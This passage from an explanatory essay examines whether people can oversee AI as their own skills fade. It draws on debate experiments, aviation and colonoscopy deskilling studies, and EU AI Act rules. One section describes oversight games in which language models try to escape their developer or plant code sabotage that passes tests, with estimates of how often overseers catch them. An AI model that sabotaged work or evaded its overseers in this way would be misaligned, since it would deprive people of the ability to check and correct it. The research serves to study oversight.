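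Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate when AI debaters replaced human ones. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find one in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, where human judges were right 60 percent of the time with no help, 78 percent with an AI consultant and 88 percent with an AI debate. More persuasive debaters improved the accuracy of language model judges, while more persuasive consultants reduced it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) links consultancy to automation bias, because judges agree more often with a stronger consultant even when it is wrong.

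These results are weaker evidence about unskilled judges than they seem, because the judges lacked information rather than skill. They could presumably have answered most of the questions by reading the story, much as a competent engineer could diagnose a fault if somebody showed her the logs. An overseer whose skill has faded may see all the evidence and still not know how to interpret it. Khan and colleagues' 88 percent also comes from selected judges. They trained 30 recruits and kept the best 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts.

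Judging skill varied even among people who could all read well. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the two best judges got all 36 of their human debates right, and everyone in the top half got at least 90 percent right. In debates where the judge reached the wrong verdict, the judge's most common mistake was missing a clear argument from the honest debater, which happened in 38 percent of cases. In 25 percent, the judge had stopped after a single round. These shares are rough because there were only about two dozen wrong verdicts, but it looks like training could reduce both mistakes.

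Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges who really did not know the subject. They recruited people online and collected 507 verdicts on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules). About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims in three short turns each.

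Participants who judged the same claim before and after the debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent accuracy. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be chance. Debate clearly helped, but judges were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time after hearing a strong AI argue for the truth, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

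Accuracy rose to 65.3 percent when Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes and weighted them by confidence. Letting the judges discuss the debate brought no further improvement. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but they made up only 28 percent of the total. If an organisation still employs people who know the subject, it could accept the high-confidence verdicts and send the rest to them.

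It is unclear whether a language model could take over as judge. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. On claims about COVID-19, however, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports 78.5 percent accuracy after debate for models that role-played particular people, compared with 70.1 percent for human judges. The better argument for human judges is that someone has to be able to check an AI judge's reliability, since humans are not always more accurate.

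Judges also need to resist rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed 369 people AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. For most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a memorable early framing. The evidence in the story stayed the same, but the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, whether that side was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

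The 88 participants who correctly named the manipulated side voted for it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Participants who based their explanation on physical evidence, rather than motive or opportunity, were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, however, and people who have just voted against a speaker may be more willing to call that speaker biased. These results therefore don't establish that judges should learn to spot rhetoric and look for physical evidence.

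To test the effect of holding back most directly, researchers would randomly assign some people to practise a task unaided and others to leave it to an AI, then have both groups judge AI work on that task. In the experiments above, skill varied only because judges happened to differ, so nobody can say how much of a good judge's advantage came from practice.

### When the overseer falls further behind

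Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used the Elo ratings familiar from chess to estimate how oversight depends on the gap between overseer and system. They had language models play games in which one model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. If J is the overseer's rating and S is the rating of the system it oversees, the overseer's chance of winning is

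p = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − J)/400))

An overseer wins half the time when the two ratings are equal, and one time in eleven when it is 400 points behind. The last column of the table below shows how much an overseer would gain from 100 extra points of skill.

| Overseer's deficit (S − J) | Chance of success | Chance with 100 more points of skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 200 | 24% | 36% |
| 400 | 9% | 15% |
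| 800 | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Engels and colleagues tested only language models, and people may not follow the same curve. If they do, practice helps overseers most when they are roughly as capable as the system, and helps little when they are far behind it. The reason to work without consulting AI would then be strongest in the years before it clearly surpasses them.

Engels and colleagues model a player's rating in a particular game as flat at low levels of general capability, rising in the middle, and flat again at high levels. Below some minimum a player is incompetent at the game, and above some maximum extra intelligence does not help. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much more intelligent. If an oversight task has a ceiling like that and people can reach it, a growing gap in general capability between people and AI would not matter.

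"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" also analyzes chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every check has to succeed, so three checks that each succeed 80 percent of the time all succeed only 51 percent of the time. With the best number of checks and a general capability gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 9.4 percent in a game about an AI trying to escape from its developer, 10.0 percent in finding sabotage in code, 13.5 percent in the party game Mafia and 51.7 percent in debate. The debate figure is barely above the 50 percent a judge would score by picking a side at random.

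One encouraging result from debate was that stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, more intelligent overseers did barely better, but more intelligent saboteurs did much better, mainly because their sabotage worked more often. When it did work, it was no harder to spot than working sabotage from weaker saboteurs.

### Does checking take the ability to do the work?

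All of these methods assume that people can check work they could not have done. For some tasks, that is true. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes a while by hand, but anybody can multiply 89 by 97 to check them. An amateur at the board game Go can count the score at the end of a professional game and say who won. Mathematicians can have a computer check each step of a formal proof. In these cases, a person who has lost the skill, or never had it, can still oversee the result.

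The same amateur would struggle to say which moves in the game were mistakes. In Engels and colleagues' code game, a sabotaged program had to pass all of its ordinary tests and still give a wrong answer on one input the saboteur had chosen. Rerunning the tests would not reveal the sabotage, so someone has to read the code with a sense of where the trouble might be. Engels and colleagues remark that their examples were often obvious to humans, presumably meaning humans who can program. The Anthropic engineer who recognised that a clever suggestion from Claude was dangerous also relied on experience, because the suggestion looked good to anyone without it.

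A flaw is often easy to confirm once somebody points it out, but a reviewer has nothing similar to check when work has no flaws. A reviewer who approves a program is relying on a search that found nothing, and the value of that search depends on the skill of whoever did it.

People checking an AI's work sometimes end up redoing the task. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. They had a sample solution and 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to recheck every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used their judgement, such as working out where the AI was weak and checking there, or concentrating on borderline grades. Those approaches need more expertise than comparing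 each answer with the sample solution.

Defenders of scalable oversight reasonably reply that the human doesn't need to do the search herself if an AI critic does it and gives her one small claim to settle, as in the dispute over the library version. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies this arrangement using a weaker model as the judge, which sees the problem, the proposed answer and a critic's argument. People who judge this way can oversee much more work than they could produce, and Carro and colleagues' participants improved on subjects they knew little about.

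The reply fails when the critic misses the flaw, or shares the author's mistaken belief and so never disputes it. The judge also needs to know more than the size of the final claim suggests. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an experiment with mathematical questions, the judge's instructions allow the debater to use well-known facts from an undergraduate degree without proof, but the judge must mark a solution wrong if it relies on an advanced result without proving it. The judge decides which results are standard, and the instructions warn that the debater may cite theorems that do not exist. The judge in this experiment was a language model, but a person in its place would need to know a fair amount of mathematics to tell a standard theorem from an invented one, even if she could not have solved the problem.

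In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call this kind of knowledge "epistemic access" and count it among four conditions for effective oversight, along with the power to intervene, self-control and the right intentions. An overseer must know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. The engineer judging the dispute over the library must know that a live system can run a different version from the one in the documentation, and where to check which version is running, but she doesn't need to be able to write the program. She should also notice if both AIs have passed over an obvious question, and be willing to say that she cannot decide.

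People can sometimes check work they couldn't do themselves, but checking usually takes some knowledge that people have so far gained by doing the work. It is unclear whether they could gain it another way. Michael and colleagues' judges learned the right answer straight after each debate so that they could improve, and an organisation could train overseers the same way on old cases. If that works, overseers could replace some of their practice at doing the work with practice at judging it, and could decline the AI's help less often.

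### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for the overseer's competence between providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Article 14, which applies mainly to providers, requires them to supply each system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, notice anomalies and stop it safely. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Both articles are among the postponed rules for high-risk systems and will not apply before 2 December 2027.

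Article 14's strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. With some exceptions, for example in law enforcement, a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds less if both people trained on the same software.

The Act does not say how much competence is necessary or how to measure it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to find out whether an organisation complies. One is for an auditor to use a checklist, which might include whether the overseer has had training, whether she knows about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation could meet every item even if its overseer catches none of the system's errors.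 A certificate from a course three years ago is also weak evidence of a skill that she has not used since.

The alternative is to test the oversight itself, by having overseers monitor a system for a set time and recording which faulty outputs they detect and correct. Gaube and colleagues would add that the result depends on both the overseer and how detectable the errors are, so a test with easy errors would make all overseers look better than they are. Such studies need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and results from one workplace may not carry over to another. For some requirements, such as fairness, people do not agree on what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues also say it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat the test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

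This kind of testing requires many planted errors to measure skill precisely. Suppose an organisation plants 50 known errors in an overseer's normal work and she catches 40. Her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 percent. If that rate fell by ten percentage points over the following year, a second test of the same size could easily miss the drop. Larger tests, or pooled results from many overseers, would give more precise estimates. Testing whether overseers can explain the decisions they approve might also help, although a good explanation does not guarantee that they would have caught a mistake.

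Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could defend whatever it had done as the best option available. When they wrote, European and international standards bodies were still working out what the oversight requirements mean in practice.

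## How unused skills fade in flying and navigation

Airlines already test pilots much as Langer and colleagues want organisations to test the people who oversee AI. Pilots spend most of a flight supervising automatic systems, and examiners regularly test them in simulators by making something fail. Researchers have also used these simulators to measure what pilots can still do with the automation switched off. The results are most relevant to the second reason for holding back, which is to stay able to work when the machine fails, but some also concern noticing that it has gone wrong.

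### Why parts of a skill fade at different speeds

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become much worse at remembering the next step, picturing where the aircraft was, calculating in their heads and recognising that something was abnormal.

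American flying rules reflect this difference. A pilot who flies by sight can legally fly after almost two years without practice if she carries no passengers. If she flies on instruments alone, which demands more thought, the limit is six months.

One likely explanation is that pilots can see their steering errors and correct them. A pilot who drifts to the left sees the needle move and turns back, but she gets no such signal when she forgets a step. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of workplace training, fits this explanation. People lost more skill in tasks that demanded more thought, and in tasks made up of separate steps with a clear beginning and end, such as a pre-flight check.

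Psychologists disagree about why unused skills fade. Some think the memory trace left by learning weakens with disuse. Others think newer skills interfere with older ones, in which case a pilot who spends a year learning to program a flight computer might forget more than one who spends the year at home.

How well people learned the skill at the start also matters. Casner and colleagues conclude from the 1971 experiment that hand-eye skills need thorough training and then only occasional practice, while thinking skills need frequent practice however well people learned them. They add that their own findings might no longer hold if airlines cut back basic training, since the pilots they tested had all learned to fly before they came to depend on automation.

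### How much people lose, and how fast

Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis that researchers still use as a reference point. They expressed the loss of skill in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. If everyone loses one standard deviation, an average person falls to a level that 84 percent of the group used to exceed.

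*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) presents results and repeats the analysis on studies from the same years, keeping only skills that involve physical movement. The table gives the average change in performance, with the number of results used for each average in brackets. The right-hand column covers only accuracy.

| Time without practice | All skills, 1998 analysis | Physical skills, repeat analysis |
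|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | +0.02 (3) | included in the next row |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Each row of the table comes from different experiments on different tasks, so the apparent recovery in the middle column between the second week and the third month is almost certainly not real. About half the results concern gaps of a week or less. Only three concern gaps of more than a year, and the figure for those is uncertain because Tatel gives it as −1.27 in the table and −1.40 in the text. The 1998 analysis is good evidence that unused skills fade, but poor evidence of how fast they fade over the months and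 years that matter to an employer.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the latest meta-analysis, covers 1,344 results from 457 reports and treats time as continuous instead of sorting it into bands. It again includes only skills with a physical component. Without practice, accuracy falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lose half the accuracy they gained from training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about 13 months.

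If skill faded by a constant fraction each month, those half-lives would mean a monthly loss of about 10 percent for accuracy and 5 percent for speed. The speed figure happens to match the d of 0.05 in the model of the engineer's practice, if one period is a month, but that is no reason to trust the model's numbers for her. In Tatel's version of the analysis, the length of the gap accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation in accuracy results, so tasks and people differ a great deal. The analysis also leaves out skills that involve no movement, such as diagnosing a software fault. Her skill may well fade faster, given what happened to the thinking skills in 1971, but nobody can estimate the rate from these data.

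Lost skills come back faster than they were first learned, as early psychologists found by testing themselves. Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. Hill learned to type and tried again after 25 years and after 50, when he was over 80. Their results give some support to the Anthropic engineer who expected lost programming skills to return when needed, though they may not return in time.

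### What pilots can still do without the automation

Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had learned to fly on basic instruments. Only two still practised, even sometimes, with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

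The pilots' manual skills had held up well. When they flew the arrival with the autopilot and flight director off, they strayed off course once in 48 opportunities and missed an assigned altitude five times. With the autopilot on, they never strayed off course and missed one altitude, a difference small enough to be chance. In an aborted landing, they made speed errors 12 times out of 32 when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic thrust still on, but only twice out of 32 when they did everything themselves. So some errors in manual flight may come from a poor understanding of partly automated flying rather than from faded manual skills.

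The pilots did much worse at navigation. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Nearly all of them could still tune the radio equipment, but they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach if they could not see the runway, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude.

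The researchers then secretly disabled the system that normally warns of failures and made instruments fail. When the altimeter began to lag, every pilot said that something was wrong, but five did not look at the other altimeters in the cockpit and drifted more than 300 feet from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings became false, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who had at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest this may be because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

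During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, and took longer to recover from the false airspeed reading. Casner and colleagues think that a pilot can keep her navigation skills by following along in her head while the computer navigates. If so, supervision could itself be practice. But able navigators may also find it easier to pay attention, and we can't tell from 16 people which explanation is right.

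Casner and colleagues also had no earlier scores for the pilots in their experiment, so they could not show that anyone had declined. Navigating by beacon may just be harder than steering. Studies that compare pilots who practise a lot with pilots who practise little give better evidence about the cause.

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots straight after they had all passed a routine licence check. They had to fly an approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic thrust, and then abort the landing. Examiners judged 22 percent tolerable but notably weaker than the rest. The number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the past month predicted performance, while total flying hours did not. The link was clearest for keeping a steady speed, where the correlation was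 0.44 after allowing for total hours.

A correlation of that size accounts for about a fifth of the differences between pilots. It also doesn't show which factor influences the other, because pilots have some choice about when to switch off the autopilot, and confident ones may do it more. Ebbatson's pilots described a catch-22: they might stray outside the limits if they flew by hand, but their skill would fade if they didn't.

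Route assignments limit how much choice pilots have about practicing landings. A short-haul pilot may land several times in a day, while a long-haul pilot crosses an ocean and lands once, often with colleagues who also want to make the landing. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test of 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline, who had to fly an approach by hand in a simulator. The short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings in the previous 30 days and the long-haul pilots two to four. The long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or the time since flight school.

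Random selection matters because pilots who doubt their skills are unlikely to volunteer. The design also helps to separate the effect of practice from that of age, since the less practised long-haul first officers were younger on average (36) than the short-haul captains (43). But the long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340, while the short-haul pilots flew the A320. In *Stirring the Pot*, an analysis of the same flights, Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) argue that Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but accept that the aircraft may explain part of the difference.

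In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared the pilots with the least and most practice at manual flying, long-haul captains and short-haul first officers. Seven of the 27 captains strayed from the approach path by more than the licensing limit allows, compared with two of the 30 first officers. The captains had about 15,000 flying hours each, more than four times as many as the first officers. They were also older, so age may explain some of the difference, and only nine pilots failed in total. The study is therefore better evidence that very experienced pilots can fall below the standard than of how many do.

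Pilots seem to know that their skills are fading but not by how much. In Ebbatson's sample, 77 percent of pilots thought that automated aircraft had made them worse at flying by hand. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation and found that they performed below the standard for an airline licence. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, the pilots had rated their skills higher than their actual performance.

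### What an accident can prove

On 6 July 2013 Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the approach in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot chose an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust back to idle, which caused the automatic thrust to stop controlling the speed. None of the three pilots watching the instruments noticed. The speed kept falling, and by the time they tried to abort the landing they were below 100 feet and had too little power to climb away.

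The Asiana accident may be a case of deskilling. The airline's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. In a presentation on the accident, the NTSB described the pilot as experienced but said he "lacked critical flying skills". In a *Safety Recommendation* (NTSB, 2014), it also advised Asiana to let its pilots fly by hand more often, both in training and on ordinary flights.

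But to show deskilling, an investigator would have to establish that the pilot could once have flown this approach and had lost the ability through relying on automation. He was still training on the 777 and, outside a simulator, had never before flown a visual approach in it without electronic guidance down to the runway, so he may never have had the skill in this aircraft. The NTSB also listed fatigue, poor supervision by his instructor and an automatic thrust system that neither Boeing's documentation nor Asiana's training had explained well. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* reports that the NTSB found the pilots' certification and qualification were not factors. They met the official standard, so either the standard missed something or their skills were not the main problem.

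The loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009 raises the same doubt. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew stalled the aircraft without recognising the stall. The two co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming, and airline pilots had almost no occasion to fly by hand at cruising height. Never-skilling may therefore describe this crew at least as well as deskilling, though commentators often blame automation for eroding their skills. The crew also had no message on their screens identifying airspeed as the problem.

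An accident can show that a missing skill, combined with other faults, is enough to kill people, but not how common the weakness is, because nobody investigates the thousands of flights on which equally unpractised pilots landed safely. Casner and colleagues' experiment provides a figure. They gave 16 ordinary pilots a failure much like the one on flight 447, and 15 flew into a stall warning.

### Rules on flying by hand

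In January 2013, six months before the Asiana crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised but did not require airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Later that year it issued a rule on training, and since March 2019 US airlines have had to train their pilots in simulators to hand-fly departures and arrivals, cope with unreliable airspeed and recover from a full stall. In its 2022 guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path, the FAA also asks airlines to give pilots chances to practise on real flights.

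The new training covers much of what went wrong on flight 447 but does less to address everyday practice. American and European rules both require an airline pilot to have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. The long-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles* averaged about three landings in 30 days, so a typical one easily met this requirement but still flew less accurately than the short-haul pilots. The rule identifies pilots who have stopped flying, but does little to detect those who land occasionally and leave the rest of the flying to the autopilot.

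Airlines can also discourage practice without meaning to. They monitor flight data for safety, and a pilot who flies by hand is more likely to trigger an alert. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid manual flying for this reason. It also reports that at one large airline 30 percent of pilots made excessive, repeated rudder movements after switching off the autopilot on approach, and that most pilots in a recent survey thought simulator training alone was not enough. Halldale is a trade publisher with training products to promote, so it has some interest in reporting a crisis, but the incentive it describes is plausible. An AI company that ranked its engineers by output would give them a similar reason never to work without AI.

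### Navigation by the stars and a withdrawn accounting program

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the height of stars above the horizon) in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning had made it seem unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy might jam or falsify the satellite signals. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, so the Navy could still turn to people who knew the method. An institution that loses a skill may recover it with little effort if someone else has kept it.

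A star sighting typically places a ship to within a mile or two, while a satellite receiver is accurate to a few metres. The older method is still a useful check because a satellite fault cannot affect it. If the receiver is off by fifty miles, even a mediocre navigator with a sextant can detect the error. The engineer's own diagnoses, though less accurate than the AI's, were a useful check for the same reason. But the Academy at first gave the subject only a few hours, and the research on forgetting suggests that a midshipman who never uses a sextant again will soon remember little more than that the method exists.

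*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that, unlike the Navy, did not know what it was giving up. For years its staff had relied on software to manage clients' fixed assets, which involves recording what buildings and machines are worth as they age. When the firm stopped using the software, staff found that they no longer understood work they were still responsible for.

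Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that relying on the software made staff complacent. Staff paid less attention to what it was doing, put less effort into maintaining their own knowledge and checked its results less carefully, all of which made them more dependent on it. Managers had little reason to worry because the accounts were still being produced. The study covers only one firm, and nobody measured the decline as it happened. The researchers had to reconstruct it afterward, so they cannot say how quickly the skill faded or how much of it newer staff had ever had. The case is still closer to AI oversight than anything in a cockpit, because the work was purely mental and no examiner ever switched off the software to see what the staff could do.

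### From pilots to people who oversee AI

The finding that well-trained pilots keep their manual flying skills offers little reassurance to an engineer who checks an AI's work, because her job involves no manual control. Her job resembles the tasks that pilots did badly in Casner and colleagues' study, which were keeping track of a process that a machine is running and working out why its readings make no sense. Recent practice may also matter more than a long career for engineers, as it did for pilots, which would be bad news for senior engineers who rely on having learned to program before AI. However, Ebbatson and the Haslbeck studies measured control of an aircraft, and nobody has run the equivalent test on people who review code.

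Pilots have three advantages that an overseer of AI lacks. A certified simulator closely reproduces one type of aircraft, that type stays much the same for decades, and instructors can rehearse a long list of known failures, such as a dead engine or a blocked sensor. An AI company may replace its model within months, and a collection of the old model's mistakes may be poor preparation for the new one's. But Casner and colleagues' results suggest that rehearsing familiar failures does not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones, and an overseer should expect mostly unfamiliar ones.

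The third advantage is a clear standard for measuring skill. A pilot on an instrument approach must keep within one dot of the centre on a display, and the simulator records whether she did. An airline can therefore detect a decline in a captain's skill before it shows on a passenger flight. Reviewing an AI's code has no comparable standard, and planting errors in the code to test an engineer measures her skill only if they resemble the errors the AI makes.

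She usually has more time than a pilot near a stall. But the pilots in the simulator nearly always knew that something was wrong, because two instruments disagreed or the aircraft did not behave as they expected. A wrong diagnosis from an AI can be fluent and consistent with everything on the screen, and then she has to question it without any such warning.

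## Doctors with and without AI assistance

Hospitals keep records of what doctors find during colonoscopies before and after AI is introduced, so these doctors, unlike the pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment, have earlier results to compare with. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining as she slowly withdraws the camera. She looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes the ones she finds.

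Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. The rate is a rough measure of skill, because it depends on who the patients are and because a doctor who finds one of a patient's four adenomas scores the same as a doctor who finds all four.

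*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26 percent of adenomas. Some never appear on the screen because of the shape of the bowel. Others appear, but the doctor fails to recognise them, and computer-aided detection helps only with these. The software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, which is any growth on the lining. The doctor decides whether it is one, and still has to steer the camera and expose the whole lining.

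Endoscopists who work without computer-aided detection software probably find fewer adenomas. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026) compared 42 randomly chosen US veterans' facilities that received the software with 97 that did not. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection rose at the equipped facilities among doctors of all skill levels. Some other studies of everyday practice found no benefit.

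### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021. The software then turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors did some colonoscopies with it and some without. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with unaided ones from the three months after, excluding the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its introduction. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

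Before the doctors began using the AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). After they began using it, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4 percent). Gan and Gan cite this fall. Its 95 percent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

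A change in the patients is a more plausible explanation. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms hardly changed the result, but the adjustment was crude. It used only two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of patients.

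The doctors' workload also changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The study also compares autumn with winter and has no centre without AI to show what would have happened over the same months anyway.

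Colonoscopies with AI had a detection rate of 25.3 percent, also below the original 28.4 percent, though that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the AI was making up for part of a real decline, and that earlier trials may have exaggerated its benefit by comparing it with doctors it had already made worse. But both rates would have fallen in much the same way if the winter patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were rushed.

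About two-thirds of the fall came from the five women among the 19 endoscopists, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues say this could be regression to the mean, in which people who have an unusually good three months tend to do less well in the next three, with or without AI. That would explain why some doctors' rates fell more than others', but it explains a fall in the whole group less well.

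*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises the objections of critics, who point out that two other measures did not fall significantly, though they should have if the doctors had lost skill. The objection is weak for the first measure, the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy, which dropped from 0.54 to 0.43. That fall of about a fifth matches the fall in the detection rate and narrowly missed statistical significance. The critics have a better argument with the second measure, the number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer), which stayed level at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half.

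If the AI did cause the decline, it seems more likely to have changed the doctors' habits of attention than to have made them forget how to recognise adenomas. Forgetting is unlikely because unused skills usually fade over months, and these doctors had decades of experience and were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on. Doctors who are used to the software drawing a box around a suspected polyp may keep waiting for one when it is off.

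If so, practice without AI may not be enough to prevent the loss. On the days with the software off, doctors got far more unaided practice than most hospitals would schedule, and detection on those days still fell.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the result more favourably, suggesting that doctors who leave some of the spotting to AI may put more effort into other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining. They call this skill reallocation. They recommend separate audits of doctors' results with and without AI, and scheduled practice with the AI off. But if the Polish doctors had redirected their effort usefully, their detection rate with AI should have been higher than before AI was introduced, and it was not. Replying to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, and call for trials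 to find out whether the effect is real.

### A Norwegian trial that found no change

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI assistance, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Before the trial, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven between 100 and 1,000.

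The table compares the results with the Polish ones. Numbers in brackets after percentages are counts of colonoscopies. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio below 1 means doctors found less after exposure to AI than before.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counts as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
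| Time of the later unaided work | On days without AI, while AI was in use | After AI was gone | After AI was gone |
| Unaided, before AI | 28.4% (795) | 28.3% (1,075) | 31.9% (678) |
| With AI | 25.3% (734) | 26.7% (1,088) | 39.5% (651) |
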